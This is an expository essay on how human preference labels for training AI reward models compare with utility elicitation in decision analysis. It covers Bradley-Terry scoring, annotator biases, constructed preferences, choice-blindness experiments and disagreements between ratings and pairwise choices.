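# Designing human preference feedback for AI: lessons from utility elicitation in decision analysis

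## What do utility elicitation and preference labelling have in common?

In utility elicitation, a decision analyst asks a person questions to find out how much they value the possible outcomes of a decision. The analyst uses the answers to assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the person prefers that outcome. Preference labelling is a newer practice in artificial intelligence. Developers of language models pay or ask people, called annotators, to judge a model's responses. The developers then use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score.

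Both practices draw on the same theorem. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms (one is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice amounts to maximising its expected value. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), observes that developers rely on this theorem when they fit one score to human judgments. Lambert also thinks that the axioms mostly fail in practice, since preferences change over time, depend on framing and can even be circular.

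### An interview and a labelling job

In a decision-analytic interview, one decision maker sits with one analyst, often for hours, and answers perhaps a few dozen questions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, divide the work into steps. The decision maker names the objectives, and the two agree on a measurable attribute for each one. The analyst then elicits a value function for each attribute, which converts it to a common scale (or a utility function, if outcomes are uncertain). Finally, the analyst elicits the weights, which fix how much of one objective the decision maker would give up for another. An option's overall value is usually the weighted sum of its values on the attributes.

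Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a real case in which the decision maker was a group. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization wanted to know which of seven categories of dry food had the highest overall impact, so that regulators could examine its microbiological hazards more closely. The two-day workshop began with two criteria, international trade and burden of disease. During the discussion, the experts added two more, both concerning vulnerability to contamination and mishandling. Burden of disease was measured in years of healthy life lost in outbreaks since 1990, which ranged from 18.4 for seeds to 136.4 for dried protein products. The loss for nuts was 118.5 years, which gave them a value of (118.5 − 18.4)/(136.4 − 18.4), or 84.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The weights came from swing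 weighting, in which people judge how much it is worth to move each criterion from its worst to its best level. Montibeller projected the model on a screen and varied the weights and the less certain estimates with the group until its members were satisfied that the ranking, which put cereals and grains first, was robust.

This kind of checking is part of the method. For example, an expert first estimates the median of some quantity, the value it is equally likely to be above or below. The analyst then offers a choice of two bets with the same prize, one that the quantity is above the estimate and one that it is below. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts strongly prefer one of the bets, and are then easily persuaded to adjust their estimate until they are indifferent.

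Labelling jobs usually run very differently, as Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes. The developer signs a contract with a data vendor, they agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor's workforce delivers judgments in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might last six weeks, and the developer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches. Each task is short. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but for training the developers kept only which response was preferred. Many annotators share thousands of these items, and typically only one person judges each item, once.

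The response mode is the form in which a person answers. In preference labelling, it is usually a choice, where the person judges which of two AI responses shown together is better. The main alternative is a rating, a score for a single response on a fixed scale.

### From choices to a reward model

How do thousands of choices become a score? The standard answer rests on an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may take any value, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

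P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so about 73 choices in 100 should go to A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert regards the model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

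The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs r. For each labelled pair, training computes a penalty, −log P(chosen over rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The penalty doesn't depend on why the annotator chose B, which may have been the better response or merely the longer one.

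Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In best-of-n, which is simpler, the language model generates n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the developer keeps the second. Developers can show the selected response to the user or collect many selected responses and train on them.

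Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning the reward separately lets training continue without a human continuously present, and on material that nobody has labelled. This can also spread bias, because a habit that annotators showed on the labelled pairs can affect the scores of many responses that no annotator has read.

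### Human judgments in 2026

Developers now train models on other signals as well as human choices. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer, and the developer rewards the model for passing. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a sum of criterion scores, each multiplied by a weight, which is the same weighted sum that decision analysts use. The scores often come from an AI judge, a language model that does the annotator's job. AI judges also choose between responses.

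*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes checkable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that software can verify, and preference-based reward models as applicable almost anywhere but opaque. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, identify rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where outcomes can't be verified. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though they disclose little about how they do it. Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

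NVIDIA is more open than most developers about how it trains its models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage of training with checkable rewards, followed by an RLHF stage. In the RLHF stage, a generative reward model reasons in words about two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA trained this reward model on human preference data and a synthetic safety set, penalising it for each point of difference between its scores and the recorded scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage with the same human datasets, and NVIDIA has published the generative reward model used for the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. The generative reward model does not use the Bradley-Terry formula, but its target is still the human scores, including any bias they contain.

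### Procedure invariance

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. An annotator who chooses A over B when the two appear side by side should also rate A higher when each appears alone.

Utility elicitation offers a sharper test because the first answer determines what the second should be. In the certainty equivalent method, a person names the sure sum that is worth as much to them as an even chance of $1,000. In the probability equivalent method, they name the chance of $1,000 that is worth as much to them as a given sure sum. Someone who names $400 in the first should name 50 per cent when the sure sum in the second is $400. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite studies in which the two methods produce different utility functions, and they attribute the discrepancy to the special attraction of sure things.

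Decision analysts need invariance because they use answers about hypothetical gambles to recommend real decisions. Developers also use answers beyond the question that was asked. Annotators compare two responses, and the reward model then scores responses one at a time and ranks sets of any size. If an equivalent question would have produced a different order, the score reflects the question as well as the preference, and there is no obvious reason to favour the order this question produced. Lambert acknowledges in the chapter on preference data that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt go further about utilities, which they regard as in many ways constructed during the questioning.

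### Random error and bias

Some inconsistencies are random errors rather than failures of invariance. People misread, get tired and click the wrong button, and these errors have no consistent direction. Suppose annotators rate responses on a five-point scale, each rating is off at random by about one point, and every annotator also rates long responses 0.3 points too high. Averaging 100 ratings of a long response reduces the random error to about 0.1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.01, but the 0.3-point bias remains in both averages.

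Random errors do a little more harm when the data are choices. If annotators pick the wrong response at random in a tenth of cases, the 73 choices in 100 from the earlier example fall to 68, and the Bradley-Terry model infers a score difference of 0.78 instead of the true 1. Collecting more labels does not correct this underestimate. But the model still gives A the higher score, and does the same for the better response in every other pair, provided that the error rate is the same throughout. A bias can give the worse response the higher score, and a larger dataset then makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

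Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between a person's answer and the answer given by a formal normative rule. For probabilities, that rule is probability theory. For values, the correct answer is harder to identify. Yang and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI outputs, because each method of judging quality also defines quality, so neither can serve as the standard for the other. Researchers can still test for consistency, above all between procedures.

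### Biases that yield to logic and biases that resist it

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort cognitive biases by how hard they are to correct. The easy ones can be corrected by explaining the logic or by decomposition, i.e. splitting a question into parts that people can answer. For example, someone who judges two events together to be likelier than one of them alone will usually accept that this is an error when an analyst draws a diagram. Someone who neglects base rates can state the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately. The hard biases tend to persist despite logic, decomposition, training and tools. All motivational biases, in which what a person wants influences their judgment, count as hard.

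Of the nine entries on the easy list, seven concern probability or statistical estimation. The other two are a dislike of gambles with unknown odds and a group of errors about possessions and past costs. But of the twelve cognitive biases on the hard list, all except overconfidence can distort a model of values. This may be because there is no theorem to show a person who has given too much weight to a criterion. The table lists the hard biases that concern values, with the steps at which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt place them.

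| Bias | What goes wrong | Step affected |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Objectives that come easily to mind crowd out the rest | Objectives |
| Myopic problem representation | The person works from an oversimplified picture of the problem | Objectives |
| Omission | An important objective is missing | Objectives |
| Scaling biases | Answers follow the shape of the response scale, e.g. they centre on its midpoint | Attributes |
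| Proxy bias | A stand-in measure gets more weight than the objective behind it | Attributes, weights |
| Gain-loss bias | The answer changes when the same outcome appears as a loss instead of a gain | Attributes, value functions, weights |
| Anchoring | A starting value pulls the final answer towards it | Value functions |
| Certainty effect | Sure things look too good beside gambles | Value functions |
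| Equalizing bias | All objectives get similar weights | Weights |
| Range insensitivity | The weight stays put when the span from worst to best level changes | Weights |
| Splitting bias | An objective described in more detail gets more weight | Weights |
| Affect (motivational) | Feelings for or against an outcome colour the judgment | Value functions, weights |
| Desirability of options (motivational) | Answers shift to favour an option the person already prefers | Value functions, weights |

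The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. Experiments support anchoring and range insensitivity, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence for the desirability of options bias.

### What the analyst has and the annotator lacks

Calling a bias "easy" to correct assumes that an analyst is there to notice the mistake, draw the diagram and ask again. An annotator working through a queue has written instructions instead, and whoever wrote them had to guess in advance which mistakes people would make. A bias that is easy to correct in a workshop may therefore persist in a labelling job. Before a vendor can apply a remedy that depends on conversation, it has to be turned into a rule, a screen layout or software.

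Labellers also have less time. Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgments of legal work from practising lawyers and valued the time at about $48,500, at $1,000 an hour for lawyers recruited through partner firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. That implies an average of between one and eight minutes per judgment, and those were specialists assessing complex documents. Choices took less than half as long as rubric scores. A remedy that adds two minutes to a question makes little difference in a two-day workshop but could double the cost of a labelling job.

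The comparison is less clear-cut when it comes to the respondent's stake in the outcome. Decision makers have to live with the decision, which gives them a reason to think hard but also contributes to the motivational biases in the table. A paid annotator will probably never use the response, and so has little reason to bias the result towards a favourite or to take much care over it. Chatbot users who choose between two responses do want a good answer, but they have had no training and may only glance at the two.

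The two methods also differ in how much chance people have to revise their judgements. The food experts could watch the ranking change as the weights moved, and object. Annotators do not see how their choices affect the reward model, and they seldom see the same item again. In a labelling job, revision happens mostly between batches, when the developer can change the instructions for the next week's work and discard labels from the previous week.

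## Do annotators have preferences before they are asked?

An annotator with a few minutes to compare two unfamiliar responses may have no opinion about them until asked. Many psychologists believe this is normal when options are complex or unfamiliar, and that people then put together a preference as they answer, from whatever the question draws their attention to. They call this a constructed preference.

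Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), uses a joke about three baseball umpires to describe three views of people's values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, as if people knew their values as directly as the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to the view that people construct their values when asked. Slovic thinks the experiments fit this third view best, mainly because people's preferences change with the method used to elicit them, a failure of procedure invariance. For example, many people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

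People can also have a preference about how things rank without having one about how much they are worth. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment in which two groups judged how serious 34 causes of death were for society. One group judged how many times as serious each death was as a loss of $1 million, and the other compared it with a loss of $10,000. Both groups put deaths from smoking and alcohol at the low end and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents at the high end. But they also gave almost the same multipliers, although one loss was 100 times the other. On average, a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 times as serious as the $1 million loss and 0.89 times as serious as the $10,000 loss, so its implied value was about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but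 the obvious one is that people had a fairly firm sense of how the deaths ranked but no sense of their dollar value.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019) argue in the reissued chapter *Poorly Thought-Out Values* that anyone who asks about values has to face these effects, because the question must be posed in some way. They think there may be no substitute for a conversation in which the analyst openly helps the person work out a view, and they warn that some inconsistencies may remain even then.

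### Bias without a true answer

An answer can be a biased measure of a preference that already exists, but if the question helped to create the preference, there is no earlier value to compare the answer with. Suppose someone says a gamble is worth $8 but would rather have $8 than the gamble. Researchers call this overpricing, which suggests that the price is wrong and the choice is right. Slovic points out that the term describes only the direction in which the two answers differ.

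When annotators rate response A higher but choose response B, neither answer is correct by default. Sometimes what caused an answer is enough to discredit it, since nobody would defend choosing a response because it was on the left. A preference for the more detailed response is harder to classify, because some annotators would defend detail as a reason and others would drop it once someone pointed out that the extra detail was irrelevant.

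Gregory and colleagues conclude that a method should be judged by its process when there is no true value to check its results against. They studied contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner air. They wanted survey designers to act as architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Their criteria include covering all the dimensions on which people value the thing, avoiding refusals and excluding irrelevant considerations. In one survey, 35 per cent of respondents either refused to name a sum for an improvement in air quality or named zero, although they valued it highly on other scales. If a labelling interface forces a choice, the data will contain no refusals, but annotators will still have the difficulty that causes them.

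In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the comparison with architecture and call for a "building code", a set of guidelines to reduce faults in how people construct preferences. They think the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, how much people will pay to restore a damaged habitat probably depends on who damaged it. A researcher who wants to predict a public vote should leave that reaction in, because voters will have it too, but it may be irrelevant in a legal assessment of the damage. Developers face a similar decision about flattery. To predict which responses users will like, they need annotators who react to flattery as users do, but to decide how an assistant should behave, they may want to tell annotators to disregard it.

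There is little evidence on whether following such a code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which decision makers first do exercises with values the analyst gives them, then practise on a familiar decision, and then turn to the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats tried it, and their weights appeared free of a known bias towards the most important criterion. Two people are too few to show that the training was responsible, let alone that it would work in a labelling job.

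### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to RLHF. They argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response and propose a way to identify and handle each.

| Kind of response | What it is | Diagnostic | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
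| Non-attitude | An answer from someone who has no preference on the matter | Repeat the item later; look for large swings where the content gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed while answering, from whatever is salient | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that reflects a failure of the measurement, e.g. a misread task | Vary the order of presentation; compare how annotators interpret the criteria | Fix the task or screen annotators |
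| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Look for stability over time and across wordings, links to related attitudes, and success in predicting behaviour | Train on it, with methods that preserve real disagreement |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political science. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were close to random. Many had apparently answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey includes a "don't know" option.

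They illustrate the categories with PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, such as one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, including a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt, which the same annotator scored 1 on the other occasion. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

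These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases where the scores had already diverged, which excluded stable preferences. The classification also depends heavily on the content of the prompt. They define non-attitudes partly by the lack of any plausible basis for a preference, and they classified every inconsistency over generic content as a non-attitude. The annotator who gave 87 and 54 may also have had no opinion about the answer, since the two scores alone can't rule that out.

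Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the distinction sometimes doesn't matter to a developer who already treats choices as probabilistic. If an annotator prefers A to B in three contexts out of four, the score difference under the Bradley-Terry model is about 1.1, which is a reasonable summary of a weak preference. Someone with no view who clicks at random does limited harm too, because an even split implies a difference of zero. An annotator with no view who always clicks on the longer response is a greater danger, because those choices imply a strong preference under the model. Randomising the positions of the responses would expose a habit of clicking on the left, but not a habit of choosing the longer response.

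### Consistent answers to a different question

The diagnostics can also miss differences between what a developer means by a question and how an annotator interprets it, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a developer asks for the more helpful response, meaning "helpful" to include emotional support as well as information, but an annotator takes it to mean "informative". When a user writes that their father has died, the annotator prefers a list of legal formalities to a response that offers comfort.

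This annotator will make the same choice next month, and will still make it if the developer swaps the positions of the responses or rewords the user's message. The annotator will also choose the more informative response on other prompts, so the answers will be consistent across items. These checks only compare the annotator's answers with each other, so they can't detect a misreading that affects all the answers equally. The annotator may even do better on them than a colleague who understood the instructions but found the choice difficult. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal the misreading either if most of them share it.

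Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem. One is the cognitive interview, in which a researcher asks annotators to explain what they took the question to mean. Another is differential item functioning, a statistical test for whether people who are alike on the quality being measured answer an item differently because of the group they belong to. If annotators disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, it may make sense to train models that adapt to different users, but if they merely read the criterion differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

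### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly how well annotators know their own choices. The experiment is based on research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another option. In the best-known study, people chose between faces and noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each of them read 20 pairs of AI responses side by side, taken from a public Anthropic dataset, and selected the better response in each pair. In half of the trials, Wu then showed the participant a single response on a second page, said that they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Four times per participant, this was the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response, so participants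 had to rely on memory.

In 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 per cent, the participant did not object. Wu sorted the written justifications by the response they seemed to describe:

- In 18 cases, participants said that this was not the response they had chosen.
- In 69, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen.
- In 42, they gave reasons drawn from the swapped response.
- In 71, they wrote something too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

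One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus. The swapped response said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people remember such choices poorly and can readily justify whatever is in front of them. Neither finding means that the original choice was careless or wrong. Wu takes the experiment as evidence that the way of asking shapes the preferences that enter RLHF, but the order of events doesn't support that conclusion. Participants had already read both responses and clicked on one before the wrong response appeared, and a developer would train on that click.

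The figure of 91 per cent probably also overstates how often participants missed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected in the written justification. Nine participants never objected there but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In 87 of the 200 cases, the justification showed some sign of the original choice (18 objected to the swap and 69 fitted the original choice). That is about twice the 42 cases in which the participant adopted the swapped text. Wu replies that silent detection makes no difference, because platforms record labels and not suspicions. That would be right if platforms replaced the annotator's label with the swapped one, but ordinary platforms have no reason to do so.

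To find out whether the labels themselves are unstable, one would have to ask people to choose again, and Wu leaves this to future work. Another of Wu's results bears more directly on the clicks. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This suggests that many of the pairs were close, though it can't separate unstable preferences from differences in taste. (Wu's further experiments, on AI judges and on reward models trained with corrupted labels, do not settle the matter either.)

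The human experiment matters for developers who ask annotators to explain their choices as a check on quality. When people didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their justifications were no different in length or timing from those for their real choices, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone thought about the choice beforehand. Wu also cites earlier research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. If annotators react the same way, showing them an incorrect record of their earlier answers could change their future labels.

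### Whose standard applies?

So far, an error has meant a departure from what the annotator prefers or from what the developer meant to ask. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right standard depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely make explicit. On this view, if an annotator marks a joke about religion as harmful and the developer's staff disagree, whether the annotator has made an error depends on that role.

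If the annotator's role is extension, they stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should have predicted what the designers would think, so the label is a mistake and the developer can overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down annotator candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

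If the annotator's role is to provide evidence, the developer uses the label to learn about something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinion. This may be a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true. The developer should then look for experts, and disagreement among them is a sign that some are wrong. The developer may instead want to learn what people in a community think. An annotator who finds the joke harmful when most people don't is then part of what the developer set out to measure, so removing that label would make the measurement worse.

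Annotators who serve as authorities decide what counts as harmful, much as a small legislature would. Their authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public and from the developer's agreement to be bound by their decisions. If a label expresses a reasonable view of what "harmful" means, there is no outside standard by which it could be wrong. Coyne therefore thinks it is inappropriate to test these annotators against the designers' answers or to require them to agree with one another.

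Whether the annotator who read "helpful" as "informative" made a mistake depends on who was meant to interpret the word. At OpenAI, the reading would have been a mistake, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. It would have been legitimate in Anthropic's early RLHF work, where the researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Many instructions don't make clear whose standards apply. OpenAI asked its annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that this doesn't tell them whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. This uncertainty may explain some of the low agreement between annotators.

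Annotators' roles also determine how much it matters whether they have preferences in advance. An annotator who extends the designers' judgment only needs a good idea of what the designers prefer, and one who provides evidence about facts only needs to know the subject. A lack of prior preferences is most serious when the developer claims to be measuring public opinion or deferring to it, because a preference determined by the screen layout is not the public's in any useful sense. Preferences that people form after hearing the arguments are different. Few people think a verdict is arbitrary because the jurors formed their views during the trial.

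### Where judgments are stable

Annotators may still have some preferences before they are asked. Slovic applies the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that annotators probably do have stable preferences in many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality. If one response gives the correct boiling point of ethanol and the other doesn't, an annotator who knows the answer will choose the correct one however the developer words the question.

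Annotators can form a preference between two responses on the spot and still give a stable answer, provided that the considerations behind it don't change with the question. Similarly, most people don't have the product of 17 and 24 in memory, but they will get 408 whether they work it out on paper or in their heads. When the preference depends on correctness, the annotator must be able to tell which response is correct. Someone who can't may choose the response that sounds more confident, and that choice can vary with how the question is asked.

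Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to a subject and develop more stable ones with experience. In their first experiment, 84 students listened to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, duration and the payment for enduring them. Preferences became stable fastest among students who had begun with difficult choices, in which they had to trade one feature against another. Annotators' preferences may stabilize in a similar way over their first few batches, but an annotator could just as easily become consistent in applying the wrong reading of "helpful".

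How widely the reply applies depends on which comparisons developers still give to people. Software now checks many of the clearest cases, in mathematics and programming. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less important, but point out that they remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. These areas include many questions about harm, tone and political balance, on which annotators are least likely to have a settled view before they are asked.

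## Do ratings and choices agree on which response is better?

A developer can turn ratings into choices by assuming that an annotator prefers whichever response they rated higher. This relies on procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of eliciting preferences produce the same ranking. Psychologists have known since around 1970 that this assumption can fail systematically. In Slovic's example, people put a higher price on the gamble they turned down, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

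### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, studied pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a large win. In one experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for points that converted to money. One of them considered this pair:

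- Bet A: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise a loss of 150 (expected value 385)
- Bet B: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise a loss of 100 (expected value 386)

In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a man chose bet B over bet A all three times he saw the pair. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he named 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. Someone who acts on both sets of answers can lose points without ever playing either bet. The experimenter could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, which he prefers, and buy B back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could be repeated.

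In a larger experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs and named selling prices about an hour later. In 42.5 per cent of cases they chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1 per cent. Random errors can produce some imbalance of this kind if people make more errors in one task than in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore calculated what share p of the true preferences would have to favour the safer bet for errors alone to explain the results. No share would work, because p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 and it can't exceed 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. On a scale from 1 to 4, students who chose the safer bet rated the strength of their preference at 3.10 when their prices later contradicted it and 3.06 when they didn't.

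### Why the answers differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and reducing it too little for the risk, whereas a choice has no such starting point. According to the compatibility principle, a later and more general account, people give an attribute more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Winnings are in money, so they get more weight when people set a price than when they choose. If a user asks for five examples and a response contains four, an annotator can easily convert the shortfall into a score, but there's no obvious way to convert tone into points.

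Another explanation is the prominence effect, proposed by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in 1988. They argued that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between two options than when they adjust one to match the other. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, describe the experiment by Slovic that led to the idea. Participants compared two baseball players, one with a batting average of .287 and the other with an average of .273 and 26 home runs. They wrote how many home runs the first player would need to be equally valuable. In a later session, they chose between players they had made equal, and tended to pick the one with the higher batting average. The usual explanation is that the more important attribute makes a choice easier to justify. An annotator who considers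 accuracy most important might therefore let it decide a choice, but give more credit for clarity in a rating. The difference may be modest, though, because Fischer and Hawkins, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), found that judgments on rating scales fell between choices and matching.

Both accounts are about the form of the answer, but *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) kept the form constant and changed only whether people saw the options together. Students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one tended to offer more for the dictionary in good condition, though the second difference was not quite statistically reliable. Hsee's explanation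 is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad.

The result was firmer in a second experiment, about applicants for a programming job. Students rated how well they understood what each qualification meant on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.7 for the applicant's grades and 2.1 for the number of programs written in an unfamiliar language. Students who saw only one applicant offered a clearly higher salary to the one with high grades, while those who saw both leaned towards the one who had written more programs. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many similar reversals and explained them in the same way.

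Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like their choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the winnings. The reversal they found between choices and prices therefore gives little reason to expect ratings and choices to conflict. Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which ratings and choices did conflict. People considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour, including $600 for themselves with $800 for the neighbour, and $500 each. Most preferred the $600 when they compared the two, but gave the equal split a better rating when each settlement appeared alone. This is a closer parallel to preference labelling than the bets are, because an annotator who rates a single response is in a similar position. The annotator can easily see poor grammar, but may need a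 second response to notice that the first left something out.

### An early test on AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings and choices for 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or chose between the two in a pair, with "equal" as a third option. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item, then checked whether people also chose the response with the higher rating. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

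| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices gave the same result in 40.6 per cent of pairs and disagreed in the other 60 per cent or so. An AI judge's ratings and choices (from GPT-3.5-Turbo) disagreed about as often. Most of the disagreement involved ties, with one method producing a winner and the other a tie in 45 per cent of pairs. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of pairs. That is 34 per cent of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner, since these made up only 41.5 per cent of the total.

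The number of ties depends partly on details unrelated to what annotators value. About 80 per cent of responses received a rating above 4, which leaves few scores to separate them. In a related calculation, Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three ratings to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5 and counted as a tie. The choice screen, by contrast, discouraged ties by labelling that option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)".

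### How much is ordinary disagreement?

Annotators also disagree when they all answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues measured this by comparing a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one of the two was "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Ratings and choices match in 40.6 per cent of cases, and only one of them is "equal" in another 45 per cent, so the same rule gives about 63 per cent agreement (40.6 + 45/2). By this measure, switching between ratings and choices makes about as much difference as changing the annotator.

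Neither figure is impressive. Because ties get half credit, even unrelated ratings and choices would score about 56 per cent if each produced as many ties and wins as in the table. The figures are also not quite comparable, since the 63 per cent compares one panel of three with another, while the 62.7 per cent compares one person with a panel. Panels cancel out some individual errors, so two panels that both made choices would probably agree more than 62.7 per cent of the time. The response mode could explain why ratings and choices agree less than that, but nobody can say how much less without the result for two such panels.

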